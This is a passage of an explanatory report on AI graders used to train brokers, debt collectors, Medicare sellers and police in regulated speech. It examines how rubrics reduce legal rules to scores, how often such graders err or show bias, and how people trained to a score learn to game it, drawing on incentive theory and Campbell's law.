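# AI graders in training for regulated communication and their effect on human judgment

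## What regulated communication requires and how AI is used to teach it

*Regulated communication* is speech or writing to the public whose content is partly set by law or by a regulator. Brokers who recommend funds, debt collectors who phone debtors and agents who sell health insurance must make certain statements, called *required disclosures*, and must not make others. Employers have usually taught these rules through courses, scripts and supervisors who listen to a sample of calls. Banks, insurers, collection agencies and police forces have begun to add *AI graders*, software that scores a person's speech or writing against a list of criteria and points called a *rubric*. A typical rubric gives points for each required disclosure and deducts points for each *flagged phrase*, a word or phrase the system treats as a possible breach, such as "guaranteed return" from a broker.

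This kind of training can teach people to deal honestly with customers. It can also teach them to use whatever wording scores well, and the transcripts may be identical either way. How much these two skills differ depends on the rule. Some rules require little more than saying certain words, while others concern the impression left by the whole conversation.

### Three rules, their wording and their purpose

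Debt collectors in the United States can very nearly satisfy one disclosure requirement by recitation alone. The U.S. Code's *False or misleading representations*, a section of the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977, lists sixteen illegal practices, the eleventh of which is failing to make this disclosure. At first contact, collectors must disclose that they are trying to collect a debt and that they will use any information they obtain for that purpose. If the first contact is a phone call, they must disclose this during the call and again in the first letter. After that, they need only disclose that the communication is from a debt collector. The Act specifies the content and timing but not the exact wording. Until Congress amended it in 1996, the Act required collectors to disclose both points "clearly" in almost every communication. The current paragraph omits that word, so on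 its face a collector complies by stating both facts at the right time, regardless of how fast they speak.

The disclosure also serves a wider purpose. The same section forbids any "false, deceptive, or misleading representation or means" of collecting a debt, and the disclosure supports that rule by telling people who is asking before they answer. *Comment for 1006.18*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the matching regulation, gives the example of a collector who privately messages a debtor on a social network, asking to become a contact, without disclosing that they collect debts. Such a message can mislead even if everything in it is true. A message can also fall short when it includes every required word. A neighbouring section of the Act gives debtors thirty days to dispute a debt, and during that time the collector's other messages may not "overshadow"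 the notice of that right. A letter that states the right correctly but demands payment by tomorrow in larger type could therefore break the law.

Medicare's rule for phone sales goes further and prescribes a script. Medicare is the US public health insurance program for older people and some disabled people. Private insurers sell alternatives called Medicare Advantage plans, often through outside marketing companies. In 2022 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, required those companies to read a standard disclaimer on sales calls. It began "We do not offer every plan available in your area" and ended by referring the caller to Medicare's website and phone line. According to CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025), a proposal to revise the rule, the agency required the disclaimer because staff had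 heard confused callers on sales calls and worried that people were joining plans they hadn't meant to join or that met their needs badly.

With the rule in force, CMS reviewed hundreds of recorded calls. In more than 80 percent, the seller discussed only one plan from one insurer, and sellers rarely, if ever, told callers that several plans were available where they lived. CMS does not report in what share of these calls the seller read the disclaimer, so it is unclear how often sellers skipped it and how often they read it and then steered the caller to one plan. Either way, callers did not learn what the disclaimer was meant to tell them.

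The agency responded in 2023 by prescribing more wording. Within the first minute, sellers who represented some but not all insurers in an area now had to state how many insurers and plans they offered and mention the state programs that counsel people on Medicare. Some in the industry objected that the text was too long to fit in that time. In April 2026, the CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) announced a broad loosening of the marketing rules, including those on the disclaimer. Sellers may now give the disclaimer at any point before they discuss a plan's benefits, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, and no longer have to mention the state programs, according to the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group. The marketing changes took effect on October 1, 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage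 and Part D Rule* (2026).

The change of timing makes the rule harder for software to grade. Software can check "within the first minute" with a clock, but to check "before any discussion of benefits" it has to identify when that discussion began. In its proposal, CMS made that depend partly on intent. A passing remark that nearly all insurers offer routine dental care would not count, but going into a specific benefit to influence the caller's choice could. CMS was unsure where the boundary lay and asked the public how it should identify a discussion of benefits.

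The rule for brokers has the least set wording of the three, and no single sentence is enough to make a conversation balanced. *2210. Communications with the Public*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokerage firms, requires everything a firm sends out to be "fair and balanced" and to give a sound basis for judging the facts about an investment. Firms may not make any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading statement or claim" or leave out a material fact where the omission would mislead in context, and they must fit their explanations to the audience. The purpose, which this rule comes close to stating outright, is to let investors weigh the risks against the benefits.

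Rule 2210 does prescribe some text. A firm that advertises its past stock picks must print a prominent legend, in the advertisement or in a list of its picks, that begins "it should not be assumed that recommendations made in the future will be profitable". The firm must also include that list or offer to supply it, and the list must cover every recommendation of the same type from at least the past year, including those that lost money. The general standards still apply to the whole advertisement, and the firm cannot meet them by putting information in a footnote if that would hinder an investor's understanding.

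A firm that turns the rule into a rubric can easily miss the limits of its scope. The rule's definitions cover written communications, and its general standards extend to unscripted public appearances such as seminars and radio interviews. A private phone call with one client is neither of these under the rule's text, though other rules against fraud apply to it. A firm that grades such calls for "fair and balanced" speech is therefore applying the standard outside the rule's scope.

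The second limit is that the permitted content changes over time and can differ between listeners. Rule 2210 has long banned most predictions of performance. Almazora (2026) reported in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* that in October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator above FINRA, approved a new exception for projected and targeted returns. Firms must have written policies to ensure that a projection is relevant to its audience's finances and goals, must explain its assumptions and risks, and must keep records of its source. FINRA said that projections should go only to investors able to evaluate them, which generally rules out the mass market. A firm may therefore be allowed to show a target return to a pension fund, but including it in a mailing to the general public would usually still be a breach. A grader that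 flags the phrase "target return" without knowing the audience will wrongly flag the permitted use. The general standards on fairness and balance did not change, according to a securities lawyer whom Almazora interviewed.

### The training loop

Training with an AI grader usually runs as a loop. A language model plays a customer by voice or in text, such as a 67-year-old woman who wants to know whether a cheaper health plan would cover her heart doctor. After the trainee handles the call, the grader compares the transcript with the rubric, using speech recognition to transcribe spoken calls. The trainee sees a score and some feedback, for example that the disclaimer came after the first mention of a premium, and then tries again. Some graders match words, some apply a classifier trained on labelled examples, and others give the transcript to a language model.

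AI practice is attractive because a trainee can rehearse the same awkward call ten times in an afternoon without taking up a supervisor's time or misleading a real customer. Over those ten attempts, though, the trainee adjusts to the score, and a score computed from a transcript does not reflect speed, tone or whether a listener would have understood unless the designers measure those things separately. Campbell's law, which holds that heavy reliance on an indicator tends to corrupt it, gives social scientists a general reason to expect this problem.

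Employers can also replace the simulated customer with real encounters and keep the rest of the loop. Police departments have done this with Truleo, a commercial system that analyses automatic transcripts of body-camera video. Michigan Public's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos*, a 2024 radio report, describes quite different experiences with it. In Alameda, California, the police chief pays $36,000 a year for the system and uses it largely to find good conduct. It rated one traffic stop as highly professional partly because the officer had quickly explained the reason for the stop. It also flags swearing by anyone present, which lets the chief praise officers who stayed calm under abuse. In Seattle, the police union learned from the press that the department was trying Truleo and accused the department of spying. The department cancelled the contract in early 2023.

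The third case is a study led by Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina, which compared officers whose videos Truleo analysed with control groups at two agencies. In Aurora, Colorado, the rate of encounters with low professionalism fell. Among sheriff's deputies in Richland County, South Carolina, who could also see and respond to the system's evaluations, highly professional encounters nearly doubled. But professionalism is also what Truleo scores, using a formula that officers can work out. For example, officers earn points for using more than 25 words to explain something, and some told the researchers that they were deliberately playing by the system's rules.

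Counting explanatory words is sensible. Michigan Public also reports that a Stanford team used AI to study nearly 600 traffic stops in Oakland and found that stops were more likely to escalate when officers opened with orders instead of reasons. Some of that difference may reflect stops that already looked dangerous. Even if explaining does calm people, the benefit presumably comes from the explanation, but 26 words of padding would earn the same points.

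Police speech fits the definition of regulated communication only loosely. The law requires officers to say a few things, such as the warning before they question someone in custody, but Truleo mostly rates courtesy and clarity. Police use of Truleo is still a useful, publicly documented case of people changing how they talk because software scores them.

### Compliance, gaming and transfer

*Real compliance* is conduct that meets both the wording of a rule and its purpose, including when no grader is present. Suppose the 67-year-old caller's heart doctor accepts none of the plans that an agent sells. The agent complies in this sense if he reads her the disclaimer, tells her plainly that other plans may include the doctor, gives her Medicare's number, and would do the same on an unrecorded line.

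*Surface gaming* means changing what the grader detects without improving what the rule is meant to protect. A debt collector who rushes through the disclosure while the debtor is still looking for a pen gets full marks from a grader that reads only the transcript, but the debtor may answer the next question without knowing who is calling. Gaming can be unintentional, because trainees who have received feedback only on whether they said the words may sincerely believe that saying them is all the job requires.

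*Transfer* is applying a trained skill to new cases without the grader's help. For example, a broker practises with simulated customers who ask about share funds. Months later, at a seminar with no software running, someone asks about an annuity, which never came up in practice. The broker shows transfer by giving the annuity's surrender charges as much time as its guaranteed income. Bad habits can carry over too, so the hurried collector could sound the same on every call for years.

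Adams wondered whether it matters if an officer has had no change of heart and has only worked out what the job requires. None of these definitions depends on motive, so under them motive matters only through its effects. An officer who explains stops purely to get a good score from the software complies if drivers get a genuine explanation and the officer keeps doing so when nobody is scoring. The second condition is the doubtful one, and a score collected while the software is running cannot test it.

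### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have used an AI grader to train people to make required disclosures and then tested their conduct independently of the grader. The police study comes closest, but it concerned professionalism in general, and its reported results cover officers whom the system was still scoring.

To test this directly, a collection agency or insurance seller could randomly assign new staff to AI-graded practice or its usual course, then some months later have actors pose as customers and check what each actor had understood by the end of the call. Researchers already do something similar in this market. CMS cites a study in which mystery shoppers posed as people newly eligible for Medicare and questioned the state programs' counsellors. More than 94 percent of the answers on how Medicare Advantage differs from traditional Medicare were accurate. But when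 shoppers posed as people who also qualified for Medicaid, the program for those on low incomes, fewer than half the counsellors mentioned the special plans for this group. A checklist of true statements would have missed that omission unless it included those plans.

Without such a trial, the evidence on AI graders and compliance has to come from related fields. Schools have a long record of what pupils learn when teachers prepare them for a particular test. Researchers have studied what automated writing feedback improves and how writers fool it. Other research covers scripted disclosures, evasion of word filters, conventional compliance training and AI feedback to people at work. These fields are an imperfect match, because a pupil who games an essay grader mostly harms herself, whereas a gamed disclosure harms the customer. Licensed staff can also lose their jobs over a bad sentence,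 which might make them more careful than pupils or just more attentive to the score.

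## How an AI grader turns a rule into a score

A firm first rewrites a law or regulation as questions about a conversation, such as "Did the agent give the disclaimer?", and assigns points to the answers. The AI grader applies these questions rather than the rule itself. Each later step, through to the trainee's feedback, loses some of what happened in the conversation, and an error at one step carries over into the next.

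### From speech to transcript

Speech recognition turns a call into text, and errors on short words can do the most damage. If the trainee says "not guaranteed" and the transcript reads "now guaranteed", no later step that relies on the text can recover what was said. Firms can reduce some errors by listing the vocabulary they expect. Genesys, which makes call-centre software, lets them group phrases that share a meaning into *topics*. According to Genesys' *Automated scoring options in evaluation forms*, these lists also tune the recognition software towards the firm's own terms. That should help the software catch a required disclosure, but it might also transcribe the expected phrase when a trainee mumbled something similar.

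The software must also split the transcript by speaker. A disclosure counts only if the trainee makes it, and the trainee should not lose points when a client asks "So it's guaranteed?" Practice by text chat avoids both steps, because the system already has the words and a record of who typed them.

The transcript is often the AI grader's only evidence. In *AI scoring best practices*, Genesys tells customers that its scoring ignores tone, timestamps and call length, and warns that the model "can't infer intent". It therefore advises them to ask only about what the transcript can prove, such as whether the agent used a phrase like "I'm sorry" or "I understand", instead of "Was the agent empathetic?" Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives similar advice in *Evaluate performance using generative AI (preview)*, which steers managers away from questions like "Was the agent attentive during the call?"

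The advice makes scoring more consistent, because two evaluators will agree more readily on whether a trainee said "I'm sorry" than on whether she was kind. But the firm is now scoring a sign of the quality it cares about, and a trainee can show the sign without having the quality. This starts when the firm writes the question, so the problem exists even if the software makes no mistakes.

Genesys does not always follow its own advice. One question on its sample form is whether the agent avoided unexplained silences of more than 15 seconds. A transcript without timestamps cannot show this. Another example question covers a friendly tone and the use of the customer's name within the first 30 seconds. AWS recommends using ordinary call measurements instead of a language model for questions about duration.

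### Three ways to check a criterion

The simplest graders match words. AWS's *Enter a script in a Contact Lens rule for agents to follow* describes a tool for staff who must use exact wording. A manager types in each phrase, and the software searches calls for it. The manager can limit the rule to certain calls, such as those about car insurance. Pinpoint Global's *Rehearse the hard conversations* advertises a practice tool for financial advisers with a live tracker that ticks off required phrases as the adviser says them. Genesys' topics are less strict, since any phrase on the list counts. Word matching is cheap to run, and a reviewer can see exactly why a trainee lost points. But it misses any wording that nobody listed, and a simple matcher treats a denial that contains a flagged word as if it were a promise.

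A *classifier* assigns a text to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "disclosure given" and "disclosure missing". Older classifiers learn each label from examples that people have labeled. A newer kind, the *decision model*, needs no examples of the task. It takes a transcript, a question and the allowed answers, and returns one answer with a probability. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) compares nine decision models with thirteen language models on data from Dialpad, the call-software company where the researchers work. On questions about whether a call met a quality standard or whether the agent had completed a step such as verifying the caller's identity, the best models of both kinds matched Dialpad's stored labels about 87 or 88 percent of the time.

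Decision models are also cheap. The three sold as online services cost $0.09 to $0.23 per 1,000 requests, compared with $1.73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate language model sold that way. At these prices, it is practical to grade every call. Human reviewers typically check less than 5 percent of calls, according to Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*.

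A firm could also use the probabilities to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a person. On quality and procedure questions, three of the stronger decision models were right 91 to 96 percent of the time when they gave an answer a probability of at least 90 percent. But when customer requests fitted none of the listed purposes, eight of the nine decision models chose "none of these" in only 6 to 27 percent of cases, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 85 percent. The requests were synthetic, and the task was sorting calls rather than checking compliance. Still, a compliance grader with the same weakness might answer yes or no to "Did the agent explain the surrender charge?" on a call about a product that has no such charge.

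A *language-model grader* takes the transcript, the rubric's questions and written instructions as input, and can give reasons for its answers. Genesys builds the instructions automatically from the question, the answer choices and the help text, so a manager who edits the help text changes the standard. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer expands automated performance evaluations to Malay* (September 2026) announced evaluations in Malay for both human staff and AI agents, with criteria that managers write in ordinary sentences.

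Depending on how a firm words those criteria, a language model can end up doing roughly what a word matcher does. According to AWS's guidance, double quotation marks make the model check for exact words, so a model instructed to look for "Have a nice day" will miss "Have a nice afternoon". Genesys, in its sample question about mandatory disclosures, tells firms that the AI checks for "specific phrases".

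### Weights, totals and feedback

The firm decides how much each answer counts. In Google Cloud's *Quality AI basics*, the score is the points received divided by the maximum possible, excluding questions that did not apply. If every question carries equal points, a call with seven yeses, two noes and one "not applicable" scores seven out of nine, or 78 percent. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer now supports points-based scoring in performance evaluations* (2026) gives the example of 40 points for solving the customer's problem, 20 for meeting compliance requirements and 10 for a proper greeting. An agent who solved the problem and greeted the customer properly but met no compliance requirement would earn 50 of 70 points, or 71 percent.

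A firm that finds this unacceptable can use an "automatic fail" setting, which AWS describes in the technical documentation for the same product. With this setting, an evaluation with a compliance failure scores zero overall. The setting also makes the grader's mistakes more serious, because one wrong answer from the grader then reduces an otherwise good score to zero.

A simple compliance rubric adds points for required statements and subtracts points for flagged phrases:

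S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − d × f

S is the score, and w₁ to wₙ are the points for the n required statements. Each x is 1 if the grader finds the corresponding statement and 0 if it does not. The deduction for each flagged phrase is d, and f is the number of flagged phrases the grader finds. Every x and f depends on what the grader detects, which may differ from what the trainee said.

Trainees usually get feedback as well as a score. Pinpoint Global's feedback report covers what went well, where the adviser lost the client and which required phrases were missing. Yoodli's *How AI Roleplays Improve Financial Services Training Before Real Client Conversations* (2026), from another maker of practice software, gives the example of an adviser explaining an investment whose returns depend on a market index. The adviser's feedback is to replace "guaranteed" with "protected" and slow down, with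 a note that a disclosure about the risk of the issuer failing to pay was missing. Changing the word is the easiest fix, but a client who hears "protected" without that disclosure may form much the same false belief as one who hears "guaranteed".

### Two trainees

Suppose a rubric gives 25 points for each of four required statements and takes off 20 for each flagged phrase, such as "guaranteed". Two trainees each talk to a confused client about the same fund.

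Trainee A reads all four statements quickly and moves on. The client is as confused as before, but the transcript contains every statement and no flagged phrases, so A scores 4 × 25 = 100.

Trainee B reads three of the statements and explains the fourth in her own words: "If the market drops, you could get back less than you put in." To make sure the client has understood, she adds, "this is not guaranteed". A word matcher gives her 75 points for the three statements and deducts 20 for a flagged phrase, so she scores 55. Her quickest way to 100 is to read out the fourth statement and drop "this is not guaranteed", but the client would probably understand less.

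A capable language model told to judge meaning would probably correct both errors. It would accept the explanation as a version of the fourth statement and recognize "not guaranteed" as a denial. A classifier might do the same if its training examples included paraphrases and denials. B would then score 100, the same as A, even though only one of them had helped the client.

Whether the grader should accept B's paraphrase depends on the rule. A debt collector may give the required disclosure in his own words, but a Medicare seller must read the disclaimer word for word. A word matcher therefore correctly withholds the 25 points under the Medicare rule, while a language model that accepts the paraphrase makes an error. The firm has to specify in the grader's instructions which statements must be verbatim.

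A better rubric could catch some of A's failure. If the client said "Sorry, what does that mean?" and A kept reading, the transcript would show it, and the firm could ask whether the agent answered the client's question before continuing. A tool that measures pace, such as Yoodli's, could also penalize the rush. But many confused people just say "OK". In practice sessions, the client is also a simulation, so it expresses only the confusion that its designers and underlying model produce.

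### Why most flags can be wrong

B's flagged phrase is a false alarm, and even a fairly accurate grader can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a firm grades 10,000 live calls, and 2 percent of them contain a breach. The grader catches 90 percent of the breaches and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other calls.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breach | 180 | 20 | 200 |
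| No breach | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged calls, about 27 percent, contain a real breach. Clean calls outnumber breaches by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on clean calls produces more false flags than correct ones, even though the grader catches most breaches. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the grader gets about 95 percent of calls right, while software that never flagged anything would get about 98 percent right.

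Catching more breaches would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, which would be 29 percent even if the grader caught all 200. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise that share to 65 percent.

These flags are still useful if someone checks them. A reviewer who listens to the 670 flagged calls will find 180 breaches, whereas 670 calls picked at random would contain about 13. But if the flags go straight into employees' scores, most of the people who lose points will have done nothing wrong, and they may start avoiding harmless or even helpful sentences.

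### How far graders agree with people

Most measurements of how well language models grade come from school and university essays. Researchers usually report *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Large disagreements lower it much more than small ones. A common minimum for using automated scores is 0.70.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies from 2022 to August 2025 and found agreement values from 0.00 to 0.97. They did not calculate an average, which would be a poor guide to any particular use with a range that wide. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old.

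Newer models do better, though unevenly. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, gave 1,000 essays by American pupils to 18 models whose weights anyone can download. The best reached 0.604, compared with 0.745 between human raters. Claude Fable 5.1, a proprietary model, matched the human figure at 0.748, but on only 50 essays and with a margin of error from 0.59 to 0.85.

The downloadable models gave scores clustered near the middle of the six-point scale, and essays that people had given a 6 received an average of 4.0. Their scores also followed essay length much less closely than human scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.42 against 0.73, so they tended to score long essays lower and short ones higher than people did.

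The human standard is not clearly the better one here. Longer essays may be better, or raters may reward length for its own sake. Rangel and Davalos also built a scorer that used only word count, adjusted to the human scale with 100 human-scored essays. Its agreement with human scores was 0.688, higher than that of every downloadable model. Adding length to the average score of the three best models raised agreement to 0.758. A developer who tunes a grader to match human raters may therefore teach it to count words, as Truleo does with police officers' explanations.

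Other biases depend on what the grader is judging. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that models were stricter than people on the mechanics of writing, possibly because they default to the standard of an idealized native speaker. If AI graders of speech are similarly strict, they would mark down staff who work in a second language, but the essay results don't show whether they are.

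Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at the call-analysis company Observe.AI tested 18 models on 3,000 real call transcripts, using 30 yes-or-no questions. The models matched human labels between 66 and 94 percent of the time. The data contained equal numbers of yes and no answers, so these figures do not apply when breaches are rare. If the best model's 6 percent error rate applied equally to breaches and clean calls, only about 24 percent of its flags in the 10,000-call example would be right. The 5 percent false-alarm rate assumed in that example is not pessimistic.

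The same researchers then changed details that should not matter and counted how often the verdict flipped. Changing only the agent's name, to suggest a different ethnicity or religion, flipped about 6 percent of verdicts. When they also added cues such as a few words of Spanish or "Inshallah", 9 to 10 percent flipped. Making the agent more or less polite flipped about 7 percent. Some of this is noise, because a model can answer differently when given the same transcript twice. Claude 4 Sonnet, the steadiest model, changed 1.3 percent of its verdicts on a repeat and an average of 5.4 percent when the researchers altered a detail.

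Notes on the agent's earlier performance, such as "needs more empathy", had the largest effect, flipping 16 percent of verdicts. Training software may keep a record of each trainee's past feedback, and a grader that receives this record can mark the same conversation differently depending on what a previous grader wrote. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little, so withholding the record is safer. The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be more consistent.

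Compliance may be harder to grade than manner. In one of the Dialpad tests, Laskar and colleagues compared decision models with a stronger language model on conversations handled by AI agents. Three of the leading decision models ranked the conversations on communication quality much as the stronger model did, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85. The correlations were only 0.30 to 0.52 on whether the agent had kept within its set limits. Part of the gap may be because most agents kept within their limits, which left little variation to rank.

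All these figures are calculated by treating a human label or a stronger model's answer as correct. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) describes a test of that assumption in which three trained people and five AI systems sorted 2,560 messages from teachers using 72 categories. The overlap between the AI systems' choices and the people's was 0.30, compared with 0.52 among the people. But an expert who compared the results without knowing their source preferred the AI and human versions about equally often, and judged that the people shared a bias in several categories. Dialpad's labels are also open to doubt because nobody documented how they were made, and some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

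Vendors also use human corrections to check their graders. Genesys hides the model's answers to a question when reviewers have changed too many of them. The answers return once accuracy over 25 submissions reaches 75 percent, according to the Korean edition of its help page, *평가 양식의 자동 채점 옵션*. The model's answers can therefore return while reviewers are still changing one in four. This check works only if reviewers look carefully, because an answer that nobody questions counts as correct. Google Cloud automatically uses each corrected answer as an example to improve the model, which would pass on the reviewers' blind spots along with their expertise.

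### One rubric for practice and live calls

Some vendors use the same rubric in training and at work. In *How Enterprises Use AI Roleplays for Global Compliance Training*, Nimje (2026), an executive at the practice-software company Outdoo, describes a system in which staff must pass simulated conversations before they may speak to customers. The software then scores their real calls on the same rubric. If someone does well in practice but badly on live calls, managers get an alert, and the employee goes back to practice until the two scores match.

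The comparison can reveal staff who perform well only in a simulation, but not anything the rubric leaves out, because both scores leave it out too. Trainee A would score 100 in practice and 100 on live calls, and the system would report that the training had carried over. Nimje writes that such training reduces violations, but he cites results for other outcomes, such as a 19 percent fall in tone-related escalations among Outdoo's customers, and describes no comparison group.

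A flag can also be more likely to be right in practice than on live calls, because beginners make more mistakes. If 20 percent of practice calls contain a breach, the same 90 percent detection rate and 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce 1,800 correct flags and 400 false ones per 10,000 calls, so 82 percent of the flags would be right. On live calls with a 2 percent breach rate, only 27 percent would be. Trainees who learn in practice that the grader is usually right would then bring that trust to a job where most of its flags are wrong.

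## What people learn when they are trained to a score

Even a grader that read every transcript perfectly would change how trainees practice, because their time is limited and most soon notice which kinds of practice raise the score fastest. Economists modeled this problem decades before AI graders existed, often using schoolteachers as an example. American schools have since built up a long record of what happens when scores carry consequences.

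### Rewarding what an employer can measure

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker earns a fixed wage plus an amount for each unit of measured performance. Raising that amount makes the worker try harder but also shifts attention towards the measured duties. Their main example is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such plans feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model, this can happen even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

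Suppose an employer can measure task 1 but not task 2. The best reward for task 1 then depends on this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is what the employer gains from a little more work on task 1, and B₂ is the same for task 2. C₁₂ measures how much harder it becomes to do more of task 2 as the worker does more of task 1, and C₂₂ measures how much harder it becomes as the worker does more of task 2 itself. The full formula reduces the reward further if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. The best reward falls, sometimes to zero, when the two tasks compete for the same hours (C₁₂ is positive), and rises when practice at one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative).

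Much depends on whether reciting a disclosure takes time or attention away from explaining a product. An agent who knows the Medicare disclaimer by heart may have more attention left for the caller's question, in which case awarding points for recitation helps with both. During training, however, time spent practicing recitation leaves less time to practice explaining.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which it is best to pay no bonus. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finished on time, but not whether he was careful and gave good advice. If the job is worthless without that care, the homeowner should pay a fixed price, because any bonus for speed would draw all the builder's attention to speed. This result requires a builder who will do some careful work without a bonus, and the model assumes that people enjoy working up to a point. Many trainees probably want to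 help customers, which is a reason to worry about adding a score that pulls them the other way. This argument does not apply to a trainee who would do nothing without a score.

They also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable ones to another, and offering strong incentives only to the first person. An insurer could do something similar, where the rule allows it, by playing a recorded disclaimer and leaving the agent to explain the plan.

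### Ten hours of practice

An invented example illustrates how strongly scoring can pull trainees toward the script. A trainee has 10 hours to prepare. Each hour on the script adds 6 points to her score and 1 unit of customer understanding, while each hour practicing explanations adds 3 points and 5 units. The table compares three ways of using the time. Its last column shows her scores if the firm changes the rubric so that an hour practicing explanations earns 7 points.

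| Use of 10 hours | Customer understanding | Score, first rubric | Score, changed rubric |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All on the script | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Five hours on each | 30 | 45 | 65 |
| All on explaining | 50 | 30 | 70 |

Under the first rubric, a trainee who cares only about her score spends every hour on the script. She scores twice as high as a colleague who spent every hour on explaining, but her customers understand a fifth as much as the colleague's. A manager who saw only the scores would promote the wrong person. Under the changed rubric, the same trainee still cares only about her score, but she spends every hour on explaining. She switches completely only because the example treats each hour as worth as much as the last. In practice, the tenth hour on a script teaches little, so most people would divide their time between the two.

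Trainees may also aim to pass rather than to get the highest score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who put in enough effort to pass with a reasonably high probability, and who may not fully know how the scoring works. Under the first rubric, a pass mark of 45 would pass both a conscientious trainee who spends five hours on each kind of practice and a bored one who spends seven and a half hours on the script and then stops.

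### When better weights are enough

A firm cannot award points directly for an hour of explaining, because the grader receives only a transcript, which doesn't show how the trainee spent the hour. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can still encourage the right effort. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. These actions raise features that an evaluator can observe, and the score depends only on those features.

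In their example, a teacher grades a test and homework, and a student can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating or copying raises its own score faster than studying does. But matching an hour of study on both scores would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. The teacher can therefore weight the two scores so that studying is the best use of the student's time. If the shortcuts together took less than an hour, no weights would work.

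Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this in general for scoring rules in which improving a feature never lowers the score. If any such rule can get people to put in the effort the evaluator wants, a weighted sum can too, and they give an efficient method for finding the weights. A firm therefore doesn't need anything more elaborate than a simple additive rubric for this purpose. If no set of weights works, a more complex rule of this kind using the same features will also fail.

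Suppose the rubric in the ten-hour example is changed to count both required phrases and customer questions the trainee answered. An hour on the script adds 6 phrase points and no answers, and an hour on explaining adds 3 phrase points and 2 answers. If the firm makes each answer worth 2 points, an hour of explaining earns 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, compared with 6 for the script, and trainees switch to explaining.

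Then somebody discovers that the grader counts stock replies as answers, such as "Great question, and your plan documents cover that in full." An hour spent memorizing these adds 5 counted answers. Now 30 minutes on the script and 24 minutes on stock replies produce everything the grader would detect after an hour of explaining. An answer must be worth at least 1.5 points for explaining to score at least as well as the script, but no more than 1 point for it to score at least as well as stock replies. No weight meets both conditions, so the firm has to change what the grader counts as an answer. It could require the reply to contain the fact the customer asked for. Once an hour of memorizing yields no more than 4 counted answers, a suitable weight exists again.

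Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that hiding the rubric works for long, because people learn about a rule by watching its decisions, and insiders learn first. A practice tool that shows a new score after every attempt would reveal its rules quickly. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model assumes that people know exactly how their effort turns into points and respond perfectly. No trainee does this on the first day, but the assumption is more accurate by the fiftieth attempt.

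### Campbell's law

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from cases instead of equations in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He had presented a version of the paper in 1974, and a journal version followed (Campbell, 1979). The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt" the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell called these laws pessimistic and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He stated them "at least for the U.S. scene" but thought the problem might be universal, because Soviet factories had responded similarly to production targets. When the target was total weight, for example, a nail factory would make only its largest nails.

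Campbell's second clause is the more worrying one for regulated communication. A firm can ignore scores that no longer track skill, but that won't help if training to those scores has also taught staff to talk to customers in a worse way.

Campbell described an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they interviewed, so the staff held quick interviews that did little good. When managers counted job placements instead, the staff concentrated on applicants who were easy to place and neglected those who most needed help. In Texarkana, private contractors who were paid according to how much schoolchildren's test scores rose were found to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test. A seller of compliance training could likewise claim to have met the agreed goal when a trainee recites every disclosure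 but leaves the customer confused.

### Seven responses to a test

Campbell's examples mix fraud with the ordinary adjustments people make when they know what is being measured. The education researcher Daniel Koretz separated the two in his book *Measuring Up*, which develops work he and Laura Hamilton published in 2006. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote his list of seven kinds of test preparation. The examples in this table are only illustrations.

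| Response | In a school | In AI-graded training |
|---|---|---|
| Working more effectively | A teacher finds a clearer way to explain fractions | A trainee learns to ask what the client already knows |
| Teaching more | The school adds lessons | The firm adds practice sessions |
| Working harder | Pupils and teachers put more into each lesson | The trainee reviews every call instead of skimming the feedback |
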